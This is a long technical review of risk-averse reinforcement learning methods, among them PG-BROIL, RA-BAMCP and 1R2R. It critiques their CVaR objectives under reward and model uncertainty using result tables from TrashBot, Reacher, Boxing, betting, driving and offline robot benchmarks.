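TrashBot picks up pieces of trash in a white area with a grey border that it should avoid. Each time it collects a piece, another appears at random in the white area. The reward hypotheses were weighted sums of three features: being in the white area, being in the grey area, and picking up trash. One of the researchers steered the robot by hand to produce three ranked pairs of demonstrations. Together, the pairs were evidence that picking up trash was good and being in the grey area was bad, but being in the white area was also correlated with the preferred behaviour.

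The results are averages over 10 training runs with 100 test episodes each, plus or minus one standard deviation:

| Method | What it learns from | Trash collected | Steps in grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | The demonstrator's actions | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 |
| GAIL | The discriminator | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 |
| RAIL | The discriminator, with CVaR over episodes | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 |
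| Preference-based RL | The best-fitting reward | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 |
| Bayesian REX | The posterior mean reward | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 |
| PG-BROIL, λ = 0.8 | The mean and CVaR across hypotheses | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |

PG-BROIL collected far more trash than any other method. The evidence that it avoids grey steps is weaker, because a second table in the appendix gives it 9.2 pieces of trash and 2.04 ± 5.94 grey steps for the same amount of training. That would put it behind Bayesian REX on grey steps and about level with RAIL.

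Javed and colleagues write that PG-BROIL beat RAIL because RAIL guards only against chance under a single reward function. RAIL does have this limitation, but the experiment can't show that it caused the gap. RAIL collected 7.3 fewer pieces than PG-BROIL, but GAIL, which has no CVaR term, also collected 6.2 fewer. Applying CVaR to the wrong uncertainty therefore can't explain most of the gap.

The methods also had different information. GAIL and RAIL received only the better demonstration from each pair, so they had three examples and no direct evidence of what to avoid. Santara and colleagues had used between 18 and 240 expert trajectories per task. PG-BROIL also had a feature for picking up trash, while a discriminator has to learn from the robot's behaviour that trash matters. More training didn't close the gap, as GAIL collected 3.3 pieces with 82 times as many environment steps.

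This task also involved little chance. The appendix describes the robot's movement as deterministic, so the main sources of randomness were where new trash appeared and the policy itself. Comparing RAIL with GAIL comes closest to isolating the effect of CVaR over episodes. RAIL collected less trash and spent fewer steps in grey, but both differences are small compared with the spread between episodes.

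### What the extra caution did in TrashBot

The comparison with Bayesian REX is better matched, and PG-BROIL still collected far more trash, 8.4 pieces to 1.6. Javed and colleagues attribute the difference to the white feature. The posterior mean gave white and trash roughly equal weights, so the robot could earn a high reward by staying in the white area. Many individual hypotheses gave white a negative weight, and under those the robot had to pick up trash to do well.

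This explanation leaves out a constraint. If every position is either white or grey, the white and grey steps in a 100-step episode must add up to 100, and collecting trash inside the white area doesn't reduce the number of white steps. Suppose each white step and each piece of trash is worth 1, and each grey step is worth −1. A robot that stays in the white area and ignores trash scores 100, while one that also picks up eight pieces scores 108. An ideal agent trained on the mean reward would therefore collect trash too.

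The poor result for Bayesian REX may then be partly a training failure, in which the steady reward for white made the small extra reward for trash hard to detect. Javed and colleagues suggest something similar for preference-based reinforcement learning, which they think got stuck in a local optimum. If so, the CVaR term may have helped by making the task easier to learn, besides any benefit from caution. To test this, researchers could subtract the white weight from both the white and grey weights in every hypothesis. This would remove the steady reward without changing which policy is best under any hypothesis.

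The same steady reward affects which hypotheses count as bad. A white weight of −0.3 lowers the return of a 100-step episode by 30 compared with a weight of zero, even if the robot behaves perfectly. CVaR may select that hypothesis mainly because of this constant, which is the zero-point problem from inverse reward design. Javed and colleagues also derive a version of PG-BROIL for baseline regret, which would help here. The margin over the demonstrator under hypothesis i is

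Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (μⱼ − μⱼᴱ)

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of feature j, and μⱼ and μⱼᴱ are how often the agent and the demonstrator encounter it. If both spend the same number of steps in white, the white weight drops out. The agent can still beat the demonstrator on features such as trash, where the posterior leaves little doubt.

Javed and colleagues reduced the posterior to 20 samples, so the worst 5% was a single sample. The best-performing objective in TrashBot therefore gave 80% of its weight to mean reward and 20% to the worst case among 20 hypotheses.

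### Reacher with an unfamiliar region

The second demonstration test resembles the lava problem from inverse reward design. The arm learned from five ranked pairs of demonstrations in which the uncertain red area was always out of the way. During later training and testing, the target moved, and the red area was sometimes between it and the arm. The posterior assigned high probability to the target being good, but the weight of the red area ranged from −1 to 1. The mean of that weight happened to be positive, so an agent that maximized the mean reward had a reason to enter the area.

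Here the tail was the worst 10%, and λ was 0.15. The results come from three training runs and 100 test episodes of 200 steps:

| Method | Steps at the target | Steps in the uncertain area |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 39.9 ± 62.3 | 11.3 ± 27.4 |
| GAIL | 5.1 ± 13.0 | 2.3 ± 1.7 |
| RAIL | 4.6 ± 27.0 | 2.1 ± 1.2 |
| Preference-based RL | 16.8 ± 30.4 | 28.4 ± 37.7 |
| Bayesian REX | 94.5 ± 70.1 | 13.5 ± 35.0 |
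| PG-BROIL | 102.0 ± 60.5 | 1.7 ± 7.2 |

PG-BROIL and Bayesian REX spent similar amounts of time at the target, and the difference of 7.5 steps means little with only three runs and wide spreads. The difference in the uncertain area is proportionally much larger, as epistemic risk aversion should produce. This is clearer evidence than the TrashBot result because the two methods were about equally good at the task and differed mainly in how they treated the uncertain area. RAIL also stayed out of that area, but it hardly ever reached the target.

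PG-BROIL avoided the area because some hypotheses gave it a negative weight, and it would have done so even if the area had turned out to be good. The test therefore doesn't show that the designer wanted the area avoided. The demonstrations contained no information about it, and in the earlier Reacher test the same kind of area was beneficial with 80% probability.

### Atari Boxing and the choice of λ

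The Boxing test has an independent measure of success: the game score, or hits landed minus hits taken. Javed and colleagues ranked demonstrations from an agent with little training by score to produce three preferences. The reward hypotheses combined three features: landing a hit, taking a hit and staying away from the opponent. Both the mean reward and the best-fitting reward put a high weight on landing hits and did not account for the danger of standing close to the opponent.

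PG-BROIL scored 23.9 ± 13.5 over three training runs, while the other five methods averaged between −15.0 and 1.7. Its agents tried both to land hits and to avoid taking them, so they played better as well as more cautiously. Hedging across hypotheses can therefore raise the true return when the mean reward is misleading.

Javed and colleagues report results for the best value of λ they tried, which was 0.8 for TrashBot and 0.3 for Boxing. Bayesian REX corresponds to λ = 1, so it had no λ to tune. Someone who doesn't know the true reward can't use the true score to choose λ, so these results show what PG-BROIL can achieve with a well-chosen λ. A fairer test would fix λ in advance or choose it on separate tasks.

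### Later work

There seems to be no published replication of the PG-BROIL experiments. Later research has extended the method's gradient and its posterior.

Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, use a similar gradient when the transition probabilities, rather than the reward, are unknown. They weight each candidate model by how badly the policy does under it, and their method covers any coherent risk measure that meets some technical conditions. Sharing episodes between models is harder here because each model makes different episodes likely. Wang, Lin and Zhou prove that the method approaches a policy that no small change would improve, though it need not be the best policy overall. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T + 1/√r after T updates with r samples per gradient estimate. They also allow a continuous range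 of models, where a single hypothesis at the threshold usually has zero probability, so the weighting error described above disappears.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes it possible to infer a posterior in larger problems. It learns a distribution over the values of actions under optimal behaviour, then works backwards through Bellman's equation to the rewards:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

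Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Working in this direction avoids solving a planning problem for each reward hypothesis. The method can learn from raw pixels, which Javed and colleagues had left for future work. Their experiments used two or three hand-chosen features.

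## One CVaR over both uncertainties in Bayes-adaptive planning

Rigter and colleagues apply a single CVaR to the total return, so that it accounts for both random outcomes and the agent's uncertainty about the transition probabilities. The agent knows the reward function and updates its posterior over the transition probabilities as it acts. BROIL and PG-BROIL instead average over random outcomes before they apply CVaR, and their posterior stays fixed throughout an episode.

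### Planning for what the agent will learn

The taxi from the first section starts each day without knowing which roads are busy. Rigter and colleagues tested a small version of this problem, in which a car crosses a map with four types of road. Each stretch turns out fast, medium or slow, with unknown probabilities shared by all stretches of the same type. A stretch of highway takes 1, 2 or 18 units of time in these three cases, and a stretch of lane takes 7, 7 or 8. Under the prior, any stretch has a one in six chance of being slow, and the average time is 4.25 units for a highway stretch and 7.17 for a lane stretch.

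After one slow stretch of highway, the chance that the next one is slow rises from 17% to 41% by Bayes' rule, and its expected time rises to 8.29, which is longer than the lane's. After a fast stretch, the expected time falls to 3.29. A sensible plan might be to try the highway once and leave it if it is slow. A planner can find this plan only if it accounts for how its beliefs will change.

A Bayes-adaptive MDP makes this possible by including the history h, meaning every state and action so far, in the state. The prior and the history together determine the posterior, so the pair (s, h) records both where the agent is and what it believes. The transition probabilities are averages over the posterior:

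T⁺((s, h), a, (s′, has′)) = ∫ T(s, a, s′) P(T | h) dT

Here T is a candidate transition function, and has′ is the history extended by the action a and the next state s′. The agent can calculate everything on the right-hand side, so learning in an unknown environment becomes planning in a known one. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) explains that an agent maximising the mean return in this process explores only when exploring improves the expected return over the time available. The drawback is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

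A planner that averages the transition probabilities once, at the start, doesn't need to track histories, but it treats each stretch of highway as having an independent one-in-six chance of being slow. It therefore puts the probability of two slow stretches in a row at 2.8% instead of 6.9%. Still, this shortcut can make planning easier. According to *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, finding the policy with the best mean across several models is NP-hard if one model applies throughout, but dynamic programming solves the problem efficiently if every step draws a new model.

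### One budget for bad models and bad luck

Rigter and colleagues' Proposition 1 extends the adversary form of CVaR to this setting. The adversary can now make bad models more likely and can also make bad transitions within each model more likely:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over δ and ξ of the mean return under the distorted probabilities

with 0 ≤ δ(T) · ξ_T(s₀, a₀, s₁) · … · ξ_T(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ≤ 1/α for every model T and every history of H steps

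The factor δ(T) multiplies the prior probability of model T, and each ξ_T multiplies the probability of one transition under that model. The distorted probabilities must still add up to one. The product of all the factors can be at most 1/α, so the more the adversary raises the probability of a bad model, the less it can raise the probabilities of bad transitions under that model.

Suppose the taxi drives through the city centre on a day that is quiet with probability 0.8 and busy with probability 0.2. The day determines how likely each journey time is:

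| | Few red lights | Many red lights |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 20 minutes, probability 0.9 | 30 minutes, probability 0.1 |
| Busy day | 40 minutes, probability 0.5 | 80 minutes, probability 0.5 |

If the return is minus the journey time, the adversary divides its budget as follows:

| α | Budget, 1/α | Factor on a busy day | Factor on many red lights that day | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −37.6 |
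| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | −60 |
| 0.125 | 8 | 5 | 1.6 | −72 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 2 | −80 |

A factor of 5 makes the busy day certain. At α = 0.2 that uses the whole budget, so the lights keep their true odds and the journey averages 60 minutes. At α = 0.1 a factor of 2 is left over, which is just enough to make the red lights certain too. (At α = 0.5 the adversary also makes red lights more likely on quiet days.)

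An earlier method, from *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Sharma, Harrison and colleagues, 2019), also plans against an adversary, but this adversary can distort only the agent's belief about which model is true. At α = 0.1 it could make the day busy but could not affect the lights, so the method would value the centre at −60. If a ring road always took 70 minutes, an agent with this epistemic objective would drive through the centre, while an agent with Rigter and colleagues' objective would take the ring road. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) likewise applies its risk measure to the posterior over transition probabilities, with a known reward.

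An agent that averages the two days into one model and then applies CVaR to its chance outcomes would also value the centre at −80, because the average model gives the four journey times the same probabilities. Averaging transition probabilities causes errors only when the same unknown affects several steps, as on the highway.

Proposition 1 needs a small correction. As printed, each ξ_T depends only on the state, the action and the next state, so the adversary must distort a repeated transition by the same factor every time. The equality holds only if the factors may also depend on the history, since the worst case may require a large distortion early and none later. In the game that Rigter and colleagues then solve, the adversary can choose factors that depend on the history.

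A CVaR over the same mixture of models and chance can also be applied to other quantities. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies one CVaR to regret over many episodes, where regret is the reward the agent loses compared with the best policy for the true model. A busy day that delays every route equally would add no regret.

### Searching a game tree

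Choosing δ and ξ directly would mean optimising over every possible model. Rigter and colleagues instead let the adversary distort the averaged probabilities T⁺, which has the same effect on the histories the agent sees. The result is a game in which the players take turns:

1. The agent chooses an action.
2. The adversary chooses a factor ξ(s′) between 0 and 1/y for each possible next state, where y is the current tail fraction and starts at α.
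3. Chance picks the next state from the distorted probabilities, and the tail fraction becomes y · ξ(s′).

The algorithm, RA-BAMCP, searches this game with Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play Go. It simulates many episodes and builds a tree of the situations they reach. It favours moves with high average returns on the agent's turns and moves with low average returns on the adversary's turns. On both, it gives a bonus to moves it has rarely tried. For the car, it runs 100,000 simulations before the first action and 25,000 before each later one.

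The adversary's turns are hard to search because each move sets the factors, and there are infinitely many ways to set them. The algorithm considers only a few moves and adds more as it returns to the same point in the tree. With the published setting, a point visited 100,000 times has only about ten candidate moves, so they need to be chosen well. The algorithm chooses them by Bayesian optimisation, fitting a statistical model to the values of the moves tried so far and adding the move whose value could plausibly be lowest. When Rigter and colleagues added random moves instead, CVaR at α = 0.03 in the driving task fell from 23.5 to 16.1, even with twice as many simulations.

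RA-BAMCP builds on BAMCP, which *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) introduced to plan for the mean return. BAMCP draws one model at the start of each simulation and uses it to the end, which avoids updating beliefs inside the tree. RA-BAMCP can't avoid these updates because the averaged probabilities determine which distortions are allowed. It has to compute a posterior at every new chance node, which rules out complicated priors.

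### What the flaw in the recursion affects

The game extends the recursion of Chow and colleagues and has the same flaw, because the agent can see the tail fraction y. Rigter and colleagues claim in Proposition 2 that solving the game gives the best attainable CVaR, but their proof treats a policy that depends on y as one that doesn't. If the prior puts all its probability on one model, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, so the counterexample from Hau and colleagues also disproves Proposition 2.

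Proposition 1 still holds, with the correction above, because it concerns the CVaR of a fixed policy. A third proposition is that the search will eventually try an adversary move close to the best one. This doesn't restore the guarantee, since even a perfect solution to the game can be the wrong policy.

Godbout and Durand (2025) prove in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that, for ordinary MDPs, the flaw can only make a policy look safer than it is. A weak adversary can cause the same mistake. Rigter writes in the thesis that the adversary's best move is very hard to find, and that the agent doesn't correctly optimise CVaR if the adversary plays badly.

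The experimental scores don't depend on the recursion, because Rigter and colleagues calculated them from the returns of 2,000 simulated episodes.

### A betting game and a driving task

In the betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and plays six rounds, staking 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 in each. The return is the money it has at the end. The chance of winning is unknown but the same in every round. The prior mean of this chance is 10/11, but the prior puts most of its weight on games that the agent nearly always wins or nearly always loses. The driving task uses the road map described above. Its return is 80 points for reaching the destination, minus the time taken.

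Besides BAMCP, Rigter and colleagues compared their algorithm with three methods that use CVaR. One applies the recursion of Chow and colleagues to the full Bayes-adaptive process, which was feasible only for the betting game. Another applies it to a single model with averaged transition probabilities. This is the only baseline averse to just one uncertainty, namely chance. The third is a policy gradient method that receives a summary of the agent's beliefs. The table shows the CVaR of each method when it planned for the α in question, plus or minus one standard error:

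| Method | Betting, α = 0.03 | Betting, α = 0.2 | Driving, α = 0.03 | Driving, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP | 9.98 ± 0.02 | 20.09 ± 1.04 | 23.51 ± 0.17 | 27.76 ± 0.24 |
| Recursion, full process | 10.00 ± 0.00 | 20.77 ± 1.02 | not run | not run |
| Recursion, averaged model | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 19.33 ± 0.99 | 20.65 ± 0.68 | 20.42 ± 0.44 |
| Policy gradient | 2.90 ± 0.06 | 19.85 ± 0.97 | 23.92 ± 0.08 | 24.70 ± 0.39 |
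| BAMCP (mean return) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 17.07 ± 1.09 | 5.56 ± 0.60 | 21.46 ± 0.47 |

The betting game at α = 0.03 most clearly shows the problem with averaging the models during planning. Losing all six rounds has a probability of 1.9% under the prior, because one loss is strong evidence of a bad game. But in the averaged model, each round has an independent 1/11 chance of a loss, so six losses have a probability of about one in 1.8 million. The chance-averse agent therefore bets too freely and loses everything in the worst 3% of episodes.

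The best possible score in this case is 10, which an agent gets by never betting. The probability of losing the first three bets is 3.5%, which is enough to fill the tail, and the odds then stay against the agent for the rest of the game. So RA-BAMCP was close to optimal here, regardless of the recursion's status. At α = 0.2, the scores of the four methods that use CVaR are too close to distinguish.

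In the driving task, RA-BAMCP had the highest CVaR at α = 0.2, but the policy gradient was slightly ahead at α = 0.03. Risk aversion lowered the mean return, which was 38.3 for RA-BAMCP at α = 0.2, compared with 50.2 for BAMCP.

RA-BAMCP's lead of 7.3 over the averaged model at α = 0.2 overstates the benefit of guarding against both uncertainties. Part of the lead may come from learning, since the averaged-model planner never updates its beliefs. BAMCP, which updates its beliefs but is not risk-averse, scored about as well as that planner. Lowering α also made up for most of the averaged-model planner's failure to account for uncertainty about the model. When it planned with α = 0.03, its policy scored 26.1 on CVaR at 0.2, much better than the policy it planned with α = 0.2.

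A fairer chance-averse baseline would update its average after every step. The experiments also lack a baseline with only epistemic risk aversion, such as the method of Sharma and colleagues, so they don't show whether adding aversion to chance improves on it. In every test episode, the true model came from the same prior that the agents planned with, so the results don't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

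### Computing cost

RA-BAMCP took about 18 seconds per episode of the betting game at α = 0.03 and 79 seconds at α = 0.2. In the driving task, it took 256 and 205 seconds, respectively. The full recursion took 8,620 seconds for the betting game, but it runs only once, while the tree search starts again in every episode. Over the 2,000 test episodes at α = 0.03, the search would take roughly 36,000 seconds in total. In the driving task, the policy gradient took over ten hours to train, about as long as the search takes for 146 episodes at α = 0.03. The search therefore saves computation time only if the agent faces a given problem a limited number of times.

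Rigter reports in the thesis that the method was difficult to scale beyond these toy problems. One alternative Rigter suggests is a per-step risk measure, which removes the need to track a budget. Another is to combine deep reinforcement learning for CVaR with a learned posterior like that of *VariBAD* (2019), which trains a neural network to infer the current task from experience.

### If the reward were the unknown

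*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, notes that most model-based work in the field assumes a known reward, and that the Bayes-adaptive process extends readily to an unknown one if the agent's beliefs also cover the reward's parameters. *VariBAD* and *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) define the reward in each state as its mean under the current posterior. This is correct for an agent that maximises the expected return, but an agent that optimises CVaR also needs to account for uncertainty about the reward, which the mean leaves out.

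The fix depends on what the agent observes. If it sees the true reward after each action, that reward can become part of the next state. Reward hypotheses then work like transition models. Each observation updates the posterior, and the adversary can make low rewards more likely within the same budget.

If the agent never sees the true reward, as when the designer's intentions are uncertain, it can't learn by acting which reward hypothesis is right. The planner could then treat the reward hypothesis as a hidden variable, as described earlier, and the adversary could use part of its budget to make a bad hypothesis more likely. Proposition 1 would still hold, with δ covering reward hypotheses as well as transition models, but the agent could no longer try a road and turn back. It could learn about the reward only from outside the task, for example by asking the designer.

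## 1R2R and a single risk measure for learning from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states that another policy collected. Unlike the car in the previous section, which could try a stretch of highway and turn back if it was slow, the agent can't try anything while it learns. The setting suits hospitals and factories, which may have years of data but can't let an untrained program experiment. The data rarely cover everything the agent could do, so it has epistemic uncertainty that it can't reduce.

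Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, propose using one risk measure for both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Their algorithm, 1R2R, applies the measure at every step, whereas their earlier planner applied CVaR once to the total return.

### How gaps in the data mislead an agent

Errors in an agent's estimates don't cancel out, because the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate. Suppose ten unfamiliar actions are all worth 0, and the agent's estimates of them have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will be about 15 on average. If the agent knows that a familiar action is worth 5, it will still prefer an unfamiliar one about 97% of the time. An offline agent can't discover the mistake by trying the action, as an online agent soon would.

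A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the agent's model is uncertain:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

*Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) notes that MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any one model predicts as u, which is the part of the prediction meant to represent chance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead describes u in methods like MOPO as the disagreement among an ensemble of models, which would make it a measure of ignorance.

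### ORAAC and CODAC

Two earlier algorithms use a separate technique for each type of uncertainty. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) introduced one of them, ORAAC. Its first network proposes an action by imitating the data, and its second adjusts that action slightly to raise the CVaR of the learned return distribution. Imitation addresses epistemic uncertainty by keeping the agent near the data, and raising CVaR makes the agent averse to aleatoric risk.

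CVaR over chance helps little with gaps in the data, because the learned return distribution describes only chance, not uncertainty from missing data. On data from partly trained simulated robots, removing the imitation network reduced CVaR at α = 0.1 from 1,416 to 71 for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and from 751 to 55 for the two-legged Walker2D.

Imitation has drawbacks too. If the data come from a poor policy, the agent starts from poor actions. Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025) also show in *RAMAC* that when b is near the edge of the region the data cover, even a small adjustment can push the action outside that region.

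CODAC, from Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, lowers all the quantiles of an action's return by an amount that depends on

(μ(a | s) − π̂(a | s)) / π̂(a | s)

where μ is the current policy and π̂ is how often the data contain the action. If the policy takes an action half the time and the data contain it 10% of the time, the ratio is 4. If both take it half the time, the ratio is 0. The agent then maximises the CVaR of the lowered quantiles.

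The penalty and CVaR serve different purposes in CODAC. Removing the penalty cut its normalised return from 93.6 to 12.1 on one dataset for HalfCheetah, another simulated robot. When CODAC kept the penalty but used the mean instead of CVaR, a simulated point robot spent about 108 steps in a risky region over 100 episodes, compared with none for the full method. Both ORAAC and CODAC use the same tail fraction in every state, so they share the flaw that Lim and Malik found in greedy CVaR.

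### How 1R2R works

1R2R needs neither a learned return distribution nor a separate penalty. It works as follows:

1. Train seven neural networks to predict the next state and reward, each as a normal distribution. Keep the five that do best on held-out data.
2. Start a short simulated episode, of one or five steps, from a state in the dataset.
3. At each step, draw ten possible next states from the pooled predictions of the five networks.
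4. Rank the ten by their estimated value, and pick the next state at random from the worst share α.
5. Train the policy on equal parts of simulated and real transitions.

At α = 0.5, the fourth step picks from the worst five candidates, and at α = 0.9 it discards only the best one. The candidates are spread out if the environment is noisy or the networks disagree, and in both cases the worst ones are well below average. The policy therefore learns to avoid both noisy and unfamiliar actions.

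Small distortions compound because the adversary gets a new budget at every transition. At α = 0.9, it can make a particular sequence of 22 transitions about ten times as likely, which is the most that CVaR at α = 0.1 allows over a whole episode. The real transitions in the fifth step aren't distorted, which softens this effect.

### The variance sum

Rigter and colleagues work out the case in which everything is normally distributed. Each model predicts a next state with its own mean and a standard deviation of σ_A, which represents chance. The means themselves vary across models around μ₀ with a standard deviation of σ_E, which represents ignorance. A next state drawn from the pooled models then has a variance of σ_A² + σ_E². If value changes in proportion to the state, with slope K, then

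CVaR_α = V(μ₀) − |K| √(σ_A² + σ_E²) · φ(z_α)/α

where φ is the standard normal density and z_α is its α-quantile. At α = 0.1, the last factor is 1.755.

Only the sum of the variances appears in the formula. With V(μ₀) = 10 and K = 1, three quite different actions get the same value at α = 0.1:

| Action | σ_A | σ_E | CVaR, pooled | CVaR over chance only | CVaR across models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
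| Known gamble | 5 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar action | 0 | 5 | 1.2 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Some of each | 4 | 3 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.7 |

An agent that sees only the pooled predictions can't tell these actions apart. Luis and colleagues point out that pooled dynamics look random even if every candidate model is deterministic.

The square root also gives the agent less reason to avoid unfamiliar actions where the environment is noisier. When σ_A is 0, raising σ_E from 0 to 1 lowers the action's value by 1.76, but when σ_A is 5, the same increase lowers it by only 0.17.

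### Three choices in a one-step problem

Rigter and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem in which the agent chooses a number a, moves to a new state and receives a reward equal to that state. An agent that maximises the mean under the learned models picks a = 1, which lies outside the data. Among the actions in the data, a = 0.4 has the highest mean, but an agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 picks a = −0.35 because outcomes at 0.4 vary more.

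The agent avoids a = 1 because of epistemic uncertainty and prefers −0.35 to 0.4 because of aleatoric uncertainty. A designer who wants only the first behavior might find a milder α at which the agent happens to pick 0.4, but 1R2R has no setting for aversion to epistemic risk alone.

### What each kind of caution contributed

The clearest tests are two tasks with random outcomes. In the currency task, the agent must exchange 100 units of money before a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuates. In the HIV task, the agent sets the doses of two drugs whose effectiveness varies randomly.

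Rigter and colleagues tested 1R2R without its risk aversion and, separately, with a single model in place of the ensemble. The single-model version is averse only to chance. They also tested RAMBO, an earlier algorithm of theirs that trains its model to make pessimistic predictions for unfamiliar actions. Rigter describes such robust methods as averse to epistemic uncertainty and neutral towards chance. The table shows CVaR at α = 0.1, plus or minus one standard deviation over five training runs, and the mean:

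| Method | Averse to | Currency, CVaR | Currency, mean | HIV, CVaR | HIV, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | Both, pooled | 64.0 ± 1.9 | 78.8 | 53.9 ± 0.5 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R, single model | Chance | 61.3 ± 3.0 | 80.1 | 47.3 ± 12.4 | 64.3 |
| RAMBO | Ignorance | 28.7 ± 0.8 | 99.6 | 52.5 ± 1.8 | 73.3 |
| 1R2R, no risk aversion | Neither | 31.4 ± 4.6 | 99.7 | 41.2 ± 21.9 | 56.7 |
| CODAC | Both, separately | 67.6 ± 0.4 | 74.0 | 26.7 ± 0.9 | 59.9 |
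| ORAAC | Both, separately | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 ± 0.7 | 6.6 |

In the currency task, nearly all the benefit came from aversion to chance. The single-model version did almost as well as the full algorithm, while RAMBO did no better than the version without risk aversion. The data came from a random policy, so the dataset probably had few important gaps.

In the HIV results, by contrast, aversion to chance may have added little, since RAMBO did about as well as 1R2R. Both cut-down versions of 1R2R varied much more between runs. But RAMBO differs from 1R2R in other ways, and no version of 1R2R was averse only to disagreement between its models, which would have been the cleanest test.

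On standard robot benchmarks without randomness, the aim was a high mean return, and risk aversion was useful only as protection against model errors. With Hopper data from a partly trained policy, 1R2R scored 80.2, compared with 64.4 without risk aversion, 58.1 with a single model, 63.9 for CODAC and 29.6 for ORAAC. When the data also included an expert's episodes, 1R2R scored 88.6 without risk aversion and 81.6 with the full algorithm. These differences are modest given standard deviations of 13 to 23 for the three versions of 1R2R. Data collected by a random policy provides stronger evidence. For both Hopper and Walker2D, removing either the ensemble or the risk aversion made the value estimates diverge in at least one run.

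Rigter and colleagues also added random pushes to Hopper and Walker2D. Averaging their results over the four tasks for each type of data gives the following CVaR at α = 0.1:

| Data | 1R2R | CODAC | ORAAC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy | 31.2 | 32.4 | 13.2 | 36.8 |
| Everything collected while training that policy | 42.9 | 34.4 | 7.0 | 31.5 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 36.6 | 36.5 | 10.7 | 58.9 |

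1R2R beat CODAC on nine of the twelve tasks and ORAAC on all of them. But CQL, which lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions and otherwise maximises the mean, had the highest average in two of the three rows. On these tasks, a robot that stays upright does well on both the mean and the tail, so a method can achieve a good CVaR without optimising for it. Rigter and colleagues suggest that 1R2R is less suited to mixed data.

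Two details weaken the claim that risk aversion alone keeps the policy near the data. First, 1R2R depends on the real transitions in its training mix. Without them, CVaR fell from 46.0 to 1.8 on one Walker2D task. Second, Rigter and colleagues chose α and the length of the simulated episodes by testing six combinations in the actual environment, which a true offline learner can't do. Ma and colleagues tuned CODAC in a similar way and list this as a limitation.

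The tuning was necessary partly because the α used in training doesn't correspond to the α used in evaluation. Training applied α at every step, with the best values between 0.5 and 0.9, while evaluation used the worst tenth of whole episodes.

### The cost of a single setting

A company that exchanges currency every day would probably want the policy with the higher mean, because luck averages out over many trades. It would probably also want protection against errors in the model, which don't average out. 1R2R uses a single risk measure for both, so it can't guard against model errors without also being averse to chance. In the currency task, its aversion to chance lowered the mean from 99.7 to 78.8.

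The ensemble is enough to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Luis and colleagues take the variance of the next state's value under the pooled model and subtract the average variance within the individual models. For the third action in the Gaussian example, this gives 25 − 16 = 9, which is σ_E². They then derive a Bellman equation that uses this local uncertainty to compute the variance of the expected return. Their algorithm, QU-SAC, can penalise that variance in offline learning or reward it to encourage exploration.

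Pooling does have an advantage when the models don't separate the two uncertainties correctly. If the networks' outputs count all the disagreement in that example as noise, then σ_A = 5 and σ_E = 0. The pooled value is still correct, but an agent averse only to σ_E would act as if there were no risk. Chenreddy and Delage (2026) warn in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that ensembles often make this error.

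Pooling also fails to account for errors that persist, because 1R2R draws from all the models again at every step. The averaged model had the same problem in the betting game. With per-step CVaR at α = 0.03, the agent in that game would treat a loss as certain on every bet and never play. At α = 0.9, it would put the probability of six losses in a row at about one in 940,000, still far below the true 1.9%. A mild α can therefore leave the agent badly exposed to a persistent error.

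Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish between sources of uncertainty. They suggest composite risk measures, which would let a designer adjust aversion to epistemic and aleatoric risk separately.

### Later methods

Several newer methods treat the two uncertainties separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses an ensemble like 1R2R's, but treats each network's predicted variance as aleatoric uncertainty and uses a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty to stop the policy from relying on doubtful predictions. RAMAC, like ORAAC, combines CVaR over learned returns with imitation. It trains a single flexible policy on both goals together, which avoids the adjustment that can push ORAAC's actions outside the data. Fukazawa and colleagues report that RAMAC achieves higher CVaR than earlier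 methods on most of their noisy robot tasks.

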